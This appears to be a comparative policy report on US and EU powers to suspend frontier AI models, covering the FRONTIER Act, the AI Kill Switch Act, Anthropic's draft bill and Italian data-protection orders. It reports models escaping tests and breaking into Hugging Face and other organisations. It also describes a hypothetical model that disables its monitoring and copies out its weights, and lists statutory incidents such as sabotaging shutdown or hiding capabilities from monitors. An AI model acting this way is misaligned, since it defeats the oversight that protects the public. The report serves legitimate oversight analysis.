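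A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" the IVO's findings. The Secretary could have this done during the 45 days of a provisional order, which would make a final order much easier to defend.

If the IVO thinks a newly discovered problem is serious but not imminent, the process is slower. The IVO has seven days to report the problem to the government and the developer. The developer then has seven days to tell the IVO how it will fix the problem, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether the fix is good enough. The developer must send its response and the IVO's opinion to the government within 21 days of receiving the report. The IVO's view of whether a risk is imminent therefore determines whether the Secretary hears of it within days as a possible emergency.

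Smaller frontier developers do not need an IVO, but the Secretary can still issue emergency orders against them. Anyone can confidentially report a "critical safety incident", but the Under Secretary is required to review only those reports from developers. The bill defines an incident to include stolen weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control and some kinds of deception by a model. The June draft also included "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which would have covered a jailbreak like the one Amazon found. Under the July bill, that jailbreak probably would not count as an incident, though the Secretary could still act on it.

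### The auditor's own licence

The bill licenses the auditors rather than the developers. Section 3(c) gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules, which must require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence on any of six findings:

- the plan it submitted for its assessments was materially misleading or inaccurate
- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
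- it lost its independence from the AI industry
- models it verified did not have adequate safeguards
- new technology made its methods obsolete
- it failed to meet its other duties under the Act

An auditor could lose its licence because its methods are obsolete, even if it has done nothing wrong. If models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, it can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer ignored the recommendation. This gives auditors a reason to report problems, though it may also encourage them to report weak ones to protect themselves.

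Section 3(c) provides for expert panels to advise on revocation, but it does not mention notice, a hearing, a deadline or an interim suspension. The Under Secretary's rules could add them. The *Administrative Procedure Act* would also normally give the IVO written notice and a chance to comply, which would help an auditor that could update an obsolete method.

It is less clear what happens to the developer. The bill requires a developer to have a licensed IVO but gives it no grace period to replace one that loses its licence. The developer might have to stop relying on its IVO immediately and risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day until it found another. Few IVOs may be available, and several developers could need a replacement at the same time.

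The bill also does not specify whether the auditor's earlier reports remain valid, or what happens to a referral the Secretary is still considering. An emergency order would not automatically end, because it rests on the Secretary's own conclusion. But if the Secretary had relied heavily on the discredited auditor, the developer would have a strong argument at the hearing. The rules should require a second IVO to recheck any assessment that supports a current order, and give developers perhaps 60 days to find a new auditor.

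### The only federal route

Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could challenge it in court immediately. A challenge to a provisional order under section 8 would take longer to reach a judge.

This clause would not necessarily have stopped the June order. Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military-intelligence services could obtain the models, and he could argue that this was a different ground from catastrophic risk. Anthropic could respond with David Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon. The clause applies when catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason, so a court would have to determine the officials' real reason.

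The Secretary has a perverse incentive to understate a model's danger. A Secretary who calls a model catastrophically dangerous must give reasons, hold a hearing on request and accept an end date, but might be able to avoid all these limits by describing a lesser danger and using an export-control letter. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that when the Commerce Department lifted the June controls, it stated that it "reserves the right to reevaluate". Congress could close much of the gap by applying the same time limits whenever the government restricts the general release of a frontier model on security grounds.

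### Criticism and the November revisions

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the Act for letting the Secretary appoint the new Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that other Commerce under secretaries need. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary about emergency orders but can overrule their advice, so this would be a weak check. The post suggests that the lack of Senate confirmation may be a quirk of naming, because the June draft gave similar duties to a director whom the Secretary would also have appointed. The Secretary, who signs the orders, does need Senate confirmation.

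Funding may be a bigger problem. The June draft would have given the office in charge $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill provides only for fees to cover the cost of registration. An office without enough technical staff would struggle to test a model within 45 days.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly too strong, since employees could use the confidential channel for safety incidents. But the bill would not protect them from being fired for doing so, and the sponsors left out the June draft's section on retaliation. Employees may well know about a danger before any auditor does, so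 the omission also weakens the emergency power.

ARI also criticises the bill for overriding state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of the override. The July text would block new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and treats some approval requirements for frontier models as part of auditing. It would therefore probably prevent a state from licensing frontier developers to control catastrophic risk. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, noted concerns about the June draft but praised the July bill's narrower override and strong auditing rules.

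Trahan has since moved further towards the critics. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the new version of her bill, according to a summary she issued on 19 November, would let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Wider incident reporting could give the Secretary more evidence for emergency orders. The change on state law has a drawback for developers. Section 8 is exclusive only among federal powers, so a state with a stricter law might suspend a model that the Secretary had just allowed back online.

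In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wants to add rules on containing models. He had hoped for a committee vote in September. By 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

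## Other American proposals: an official's order or a judge's

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would halt a model and then decide whether the halt was justified. Two rival proposals assign these powers differently. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown, which the company could challenge afterwards. A bill that Anthropic drafted and showed to lawmakers would require the government to persuade a federal judge first. Neither proposal would license developers, but both specify who could order a frontier model offline and whose approval, if anyone's, they would need.

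### An order from Homeland Security

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A cloud company that runs another firm's model for its own customers could therefore fall under the bill too.

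These companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

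- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal nobody intended, for example by altering its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

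DHS could act only after an incident had happened, so it could do little about the nerve-agent model from the earlier examples. That model does what its user asks and hides nothing, so DHS would probably have to wait until people died. A jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 probably would not qualify as an incident either, although Lieu cited Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in support of the bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

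The bill may also not cover the incident that made it newsworthy. Days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were being evaluated at the time, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". DHS could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that another company's servers are not one. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, so the developer could argue that the exclusion still applies. The text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the gap. Congress could close it by ending the exclusion as soon as a model acts on a system outside the test.

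Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has a veto. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company gets no advance notice or hearing. The bill does not require DHS to give the company reasons, although the Secretary must report the determination to Congress.

Once the order arrives, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays offline in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails and the order stays in force. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an order eventually lapses if the official does nothing. The order here has no end date, and the bill contains no test for lifting it. A company that disobeys is entitled to a hearing before DHS fines it up to $20 million a day, but not to a hearing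 on the shutdown itself.

The company does get to court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. It can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order at any time in the first 60 days, and the bill does not stop the judges from pausing the order during the review.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu wants Congress to pass it this year. He has said that it does not cover open models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

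### A judge's permission

Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the danger is foreseeable and imminent. The thresholds resemble the FRONTIER Act's, at over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A nerve agent is a chemical weapon, so on this description the nerve-agent model would fall outside Anthropic's draft too.

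Even when a model meets the test, the Commerce Department cannot stop it without an order from a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that Commerce must make its own detailed case, separate from an outside evaluator's findings. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, Commerce must also show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Calvin's comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

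The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, but it is unclear how far this bar extends. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the blocking power "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls", in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If Cimino is right, Commerce could still send a letter like the one in June 2026 without going to a judge, and an official in a hurry would presumably do so.

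State courts would lose power as well. Hashim reports that Anthropic wrote the draft to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This could matter soon, because eight states are suing OpenAI and, according to Mowshowitz, want a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. They can seek such an order without a federal AI law. Calvin argues that Anthropic's draft would probably make these orders harder to get.

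### An escape on a Friday evening

Suppose a developer's engineers use a model that the company also sells to the public. At 7 pm on a Friday, an outside evaluator concludes that one copy of the model has disabled its monitoring and gained access to its own weights. That copy may already have sent the weights to a rented server. The developer insists that the problem is under control and keeps the model running.

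The Kill Switch Act gives evaluators no role and allows the developer 15 days to report the incident. But suppose the evaluator telephones DHS at once. The incident clearly counts as a loss of control, because the bill lists both things the model did as examples and doesn't require that anyone was hurt. The Secretary consults the other two officials by telephone and orders a shutdown at 11 pm.

The developer must preserve the model's weights and activity records, which protects the evidence for both sides. It has until 11 pm on Sunday to request reconsideration, which may be before its engineers know what happened. If it asks at the last minute, DHS has until the following Friday night to reply. The developer could go to the appeals court on Saturday instead, but the judges would have very little written evidence to review.

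Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has 72 hours from completing its assessment to report an imminent risk, so it could lawfully wait until 7 pm on Monday. Even if it calls Commerce on Friday, officials still have to write their case and convince a judge that the escape threatens a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 casualties. Mowshowitz objects that the Hugging Face attack would not have met these thresholds. This is too hasty as a criticism of the blocking power, which depends on the risk and not on the damage so far. But it does identify Commerce's difficulty on Friday night, when officials would have to predict what an escaped model will do next.

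How long this takes depends on the judge. Cimino wants courts to be able to act as quickly here as they can in urgent workplace-safety cases, and Mowshowitz points out that in those cases a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the company. If a judge could do the same here, the model could be offline on Saturday. A judge who wanted to hear from the developer and examine the technical evidence independently might need until the middle of the week.

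The due-process example used invented figures of $50 million of harm a day, $10 million of daily cost to the developer and a 30% chance of error. On those figures, leaving the model online for four days while the judge decides costs the public 0.7 × $50m × 4 = $140 million on average. Shutting it down for those four days costs the developer an average of 0.3 × $10m × 4 = $12 million. Waiting would be better only if more than five in six such reports were wrong.

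In this case, shutting down the developer's service under either design would not stop a copy running on someone else's server. The Kill Switch Act probably does not cover the company renting out that server unless it also sells access to the model. The Act might not cover the developer either if it had never released the model, because the Act applies only to companies that offer the technology to others. Anthropic's draft is better on this last point because it lets a judge halt a developer's internal use.

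### Speed against independence

The arithmetic assumes that officials act in good faith, which Anthropic has reason to doubt. In the dispute over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, the government had to submit evidence to justify its actions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) says of that evidence, "The record is slim." Judge Rita Lin did not rule the designation unlawful retaliation until 27 August, six months after the first announcement, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). If officials had needed a judge's permission, they would have had to produce that evidence in February.

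Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he makes a similar argument in its favour. He suggests that even people who take safety seriously might want to limit an emergency power, because a president could easily use it against an AI company he disliked. A developer that expects to lose its main product within hours may give in to an unrelated demand under the mere threat of an order, which leaves no order for a court to review.

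Lieu's bill does little about this, which is surprising because, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, he signed the House members' letter questioning the June order. Five weeks later, he proposed giving another department a shutdown power with no criteria for restoring access. But his bill limits that power to listed incidents, which export law did not.

The argument for letting an official act first is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons with workplace safety understate the danger, since an error with frontier AI could mean a permanent loss of control. He would have the government take the model down first and argue about it later. Expertise is another reason to prefer an official, since a judge would have to resolve disputes between engineers over a weekend. This reason supports Commerce more than DHS, because Commerce already has CAISI to test models.

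Critics particularly dislike a clause in Anthropic's draft that directs the judge to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Calvin objects that the clause omits the harm of leaving the model online. The draft partly addresses this, because Commerce must already have proved an imminent catastrophe by then. But it is hard to see what loss to the developer could outweigh such a catastrophe, so the clause either has no effect or blocks orders that a judge should make.

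Anthropic would benefit from that clause, since its draft would regulate Anthropic itself. The draft is based on the company's June policy paper, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would cover developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic is well above those thresholds. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. Anthropic's experience makes its warnings about abuse worth hearing, but it also has a commercial interest in setting a high bar. Cimino accepts that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed".

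The framework contains a better idea than either bill. One of its options is a provisional remedy for imminent catastrophic risks, which the government would have to reverse after a set period unless a court upheld it. On that Friday evening, Commerce could stop the model at 11 pm but would have to lift the order unless a judge upheld it within, say, a week. The government could act as quickly as under the Kill Switch Act, but officials would still have to show their evidence to an independent judge. As far as press accounts show, Anthropic left this option out of the draft. Mowshowitz also wants a formal shutdown power that companies can quickly challenge in court, so the two sides may disagree less than they appear to.

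### Evaluators without a licence

Everything in the Friday example depends on an evaluator noticing and reporting the escape. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves as qualified, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim reports that Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

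Evaluators would have no licence for Commerce to suspend if they were careless. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators, so it would apparently have little basis for striking one off the register. Developers would at least avoid the FRONTIER Act's risk of suddenly being left without a licensed evaluator. But a serious drawback is that nobody can act on a report that a lax evaluator never makes, and a judge's ability to ignore bad reports does not solve this.

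Anthropic's more ambitious framework suggested exploring licences for evaluators, having agencies rate them and randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers. Cimino says the company will soon propose requirements for evaluators and is still considering how to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. He also wants the draft to be clearer that states can set standards for evaluators. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft.

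### The Senate negotiations

Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, have been working on a separate bill. In September, Semafor called it the only viable option before 2027 and reported that they might introduce it within a week. The text was not public, but Cruz described its subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", so the bill might not cover an escaped model.

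The senators later came close to an agreement, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a Punchbowl report. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly and objected to giving Commerce an "ongoing injunction power". An injunction is normally a court order, so the dispute may have been about how long Commerce could keep seeking one rather than whether a judge should decide.

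## The EU AI Act: restricting or withdrawing a model across the Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can take an AI model off the market in every member state without a judge's prior permission. American lawmakers are still debating such a power. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. National authorities police most AI systems, the products that companies build with models, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A measure against a system starts in one country and can then spread to the others.

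Developers do not need a licence to sell a model in the EU, so the Commission has none to revoke. The Act takes its terms from product safety. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, "withdrawal" of an AI system means preventing its supply on the market. "Recall" means getting it back from the organisations that use it, or disabling it. Both can work like a suspension, since the company may be able to return to the market once it has fixed the problem. These definitions cover systems, but the Commission can also withdraw or recall a model. Recalling a model that runs on the developer's own servers presumably means switching it off for European users.

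### From an alert to a withdrawal

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, call for members to make their declarations of interest public, which should help a developer spot an expert with ties to a competitor.

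An alert lets the Commission use its investigative powers after informing a board of national representatives. The alert does not itself restrict anything, and the Commission can decide to do nothing.

In the nerve-agent case, the auditor's report would not count as a qualified alert. The auditor would have to persuade the panel to issue one, or write to the AI Office, which might not respond. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two other channels. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously, and a company that has built a product on a model can complain about the model's developer. The public complaints tool does not cover model developers' duties. A rival therefore has no formal right to complain unless it is also a customer.

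Once the Commission opens an inquiry, it has three main powers:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information by a deadline
- Article 92 lets it test the model, either because the documents were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert
- Article 93 lets it request changes, restrictions, withdrawal or recall

To test a model, the European Commission can ask for its weights and for as much access as the developer's own employees have, under the procedures set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can make the developer turn off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months.

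Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) reproduces the original text, which lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on the much harsher measures of restriction, withdrawal and recall does not mention an evaluation and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". On this wording, the Commission could request a withdrawal based on someone else's tests, though a court would probably still expect it to show why a milder measure was not enough.

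The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request under Article 93 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A very large developer might accept a 3% fine to keep a profitable model on sale, though the Commission could presumably open a fresh case if the refusal continued.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the developer's promises legally binding and close the matter. A similar step would have clarified the terms of Anthropic's settlement with the US government in June 2026.

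Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts in the year before its full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel that sends them until 1 June 2026, so no alerts could be sent for the first ten months of that year.

### How long a developer has to answer

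Article 94 gives model developers the procedural rights that EU law already gives to makers of ordinary products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond. It can act without waiting for a response if health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act makes the matter too urgent, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

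Under its procedural rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a "prima facie finding" that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence so far points to a breach. The rules set no maximum length for such an order and no deadline for the hearing that follows. EU competition law, by contrast, requires the Commission to specify how long its interim measures will last.

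A developer could challenge this power in at least two ways. It could argue that the developer broke no rule. If the nerve-agent model is dangerous without any breach, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead. It could also argue that the Commission had no authority to create the power. The extract in the European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings, and a ban on selling a model goes well beyond an arrangement. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the new rule only sets out how to do so quickly. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the Commission has not used the power.

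Developers get more time to respond when the Commission wants to fine them. The Commission must first send them its preliminary findings, and they have at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* shows that an earlier draft allowed only 14 days. Oddly, a developer could have 21 days to contest a fine but only 10 working days, about two weeks, to contest losing the whole European market.

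In a case that could lead to a fine, the developer can also see the evidence after it receives the preliminary findings. It receives every document those findings mention, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers and technical experts can see the full file, and they may not see the scientific panel's internal documents or the Commission's correspondence with other authorities. Outside experts may take longer than the developer's own engineers to explain a strange test result. If the case depends on how an auditor prompted the model, the Commission should let the engineers see those prompts.

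The European Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments, if the case was closed on the basis of misleading information, or if the systemic risks change significantly. This is sensible for models whose abilities people keep discovering after release, but it means the developer never gets a final clearance.

A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision against its model. Suing does not pause the decision, but the court's president can suspend it if the developer shows that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. If the developer challenges a fine, the court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

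### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission had not restricted or withdrawn a model by early December 2026, but it had sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is probably right, since he is a lawyer who represents model providers. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Others, including some of the most advanced developers, had to explain how they secure their models and monitor their use.

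The more serious inquiries concern the models that broke out of tests over the summer. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to officials quoted in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). This was first reported in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

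The scientific panel discussed loss-of-control incidents at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the requests followed the panel's advice. None of these reports mentions a qualified alert, so the inquiries seem to have started with the developers' own disclosures.

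OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* on the French technology site KultureGeek, though other reports do not confirm the date. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

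The companies' best defence is that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not "testing in real world conditions". A Commission official told reporters that the exemption covers a model inside its test environment, but that the Act applies once the model escapes and affects the EU market. That reading makes practical sense, since people outside the laboratory bear the harm, but the exemption depends on whether the developer has released the model, not on where it is running. An accidental escape is also not obviously a real-world test. The defence would be weaker if the developer was testing a model it already sold.

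Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission would be safer arguing that the escapes show a failure to assess risk. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the models. The Commission could treat the escapes as evidence that a company ran its safety programme badly, without claiming that the Act governs each test.

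If the companies are right about the exemption, the Commission cannot halt a dangerous model during training. Withdrawal would have been of little use in these cases anyway, because taking a public version of Claude off sale would not have stopped Anthropic from testing another version, and the Commission cannot withdraw a model that its developer has never released. The Commission would need a power closer to the FRONTIER Act's power over internal use.

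### When one country's measure binds the others

Article 79 covers AI systems that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. A national authority that suspects such a risk must evaluate the system. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it by a set deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority takes provisional measures in its own country, such as a sales ban, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

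The other countries' authorities then have three months to object. If neither they nor the Commission objects, the measure counts as justified, and every country must take appropriate restrictive measures of its own. If any of them objects, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide the matter under Article 81. It then either extends the restriction to the whole Union or requires the first country to lift it.

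Suppose a company develops a program that ranks job applicants. It starts selling the program in December 2027, when the rules for such high-risk systems begin to apply. Researchers report that the program rejects disabled applicants, and the French authority confirms this. The table shows one possible timetable for 2028.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | The authority sends the company its case and allows 10 working days for a reply |
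| 7 February | It orders the company to correct the program within 15 working days |
| 28 February | The period ends and the program is still faulty |
| 1 March | The authority bans sales in France, and the Commission and other countries receive notice |
| 1 June | Last day for objections; without any, the ban counts as justified and other countries must act |
| 1 September | Deadline for the Commission's decision if someone has objected |

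Even without an objection, more than four months pass between the first letter and the point when other countries must act. Employers in Germany could use the program throughout that time, unless German officials acted on their own. The French authority could speed up its own ban by skipping the advance hearing in an emergency or giving the company a single day to fix the fault, but the other countries would still have three months to object.

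The timetable is much shorter if the company has broken one of the Act's outright prohibitions. Other authorities then have 30 days to object, and the Commission must decide within 60 days of the notification. In the example, these periods would end on 31 March and around the end of April. New prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026 (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). They cover image generators sold without reasonable safeguards against producing sexual images of children, or of real people who have not consented (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

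Tacit approval spares the other 26 authorities from repeating the same tests and prevents one slow authority from delaying the rest. But an authority may stay silent only because nobody had time to read the file. A small country with two AI specialists is unlikely to re-examine a French evaluation within three months. The company cannot object itself, so it must persuade another authority or the Commission to object, and separately challenge the ban in the French courts. If a French court later cancelled the ban, no rule in the Act would automatically end the bans elsewhere.

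A better rule would require at least one other authority to check the main evidence before silence counts as approval. The first authority could make this easy by sending its test data and the company's reply with the notification. The Act already requires it to pass on the company's arguments.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. It does not apply to general-purpose models. The authority can require the company to remove the risk, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified.

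Developers of frontier models will rarely face this national procedure for their own products. According to Mondaq, the AI Office also oversees systems built by the same company as the underlying model, so a case about a developer's own chatbot would normally go to that office. The national procedure matters more to the many companies that build products on another company's model.

### When a certifier loses its designation

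Some high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices that use AI, need a certificate before they can go on sale. The certificate comes from a notified body, which is a company or institute that a member state has designated to check products. General-purpose models do not need certificates, but the rules for notified bodies are useful because they deal with a problem the FRONTIER Act leaves open, which is what happens to a developer when its auditor loses its licence.

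Under Article 36, a national authority that has good reason to doubt a notified body must investigate, explain its objections and let the body respond. The authority can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The body has 10 days to tell its customers. Within three months, the authority must report on how the change affects the certificates the body has issued, and require the body to suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted.

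The other certificates do not end automatically. After a suspension, they stay valid if, within a month, the authority confirms that they pose no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the body's problems. They also stay valid if the authority confirms that no new certificates will be issued during the suspension and states whether the body can remain responsible for existing ones. If the body can't, the product's maker has three months to show that another body has temporarily taken over.

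When a notified body loses its designation, its certificates can remain valid for nine months if the authority in the maker's home country confirms that the product is safe and another notified body takes responsibility for it immediately. The new body has 12 months from the withdrawal to finish its assessment, so a certificate could expire up to three months before the assessment ends. To cover that gap, the authority can extend the certificate three months at a time. The extensions "shall not exceed 12 months in total", a limit that might apply to the extensions alone or also include the initial nine months.

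These rules protect a maker that did nothing wrong without assuming a bad certifier's work was sound. They would work fairly well for AI auditors, though nine months is a long time to rely on a discredited auditor's assessment of a frontier model. A regulator could ask the replacement auditor to recheck the most dangerous capabilities within weeks and allow longer for the rest.

Article 37 deals with a national authority that protects a certifier, or "notified body", that it has designated. The Commission can itself investigate the notified body and ask the country concerned to act. If the country does not, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation by a formal decision, which a committee of member states must consider first.

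### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Europe's best-known halts of AI services were ordered under data-protection law. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately, without a hearing. The Garante cited the leak and also objected that OpenAI appeared to have no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not properly inform people about the collection, and did not check users' ages.

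The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to explain what it was doing about these problems and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy because it could hardly run the service there without processing Italians' data, although the Garante had not ordered a shutdown.

The Garante and OpenAI met on 5 April. On 11 April, the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, identify a legal basis for doing so, let people object to the use of their data and ask users to confirm their age. It had until the end of September to introduce an age-verification system. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after OpenAI blocked it there.

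The Garante's order lasted longer than the one against Fable 5, but OpenAI knew within 12 days what it had to do. The Garante also let the service return before every problem was solved. It continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, about 20 months after the service came back. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 while the appeal was pending. Italians could still use ChatGPT during the investigation and appeal.

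The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular in January 2025. On 28 January, it asked the two companies behind the service what data they collected and whether they stored it in China, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

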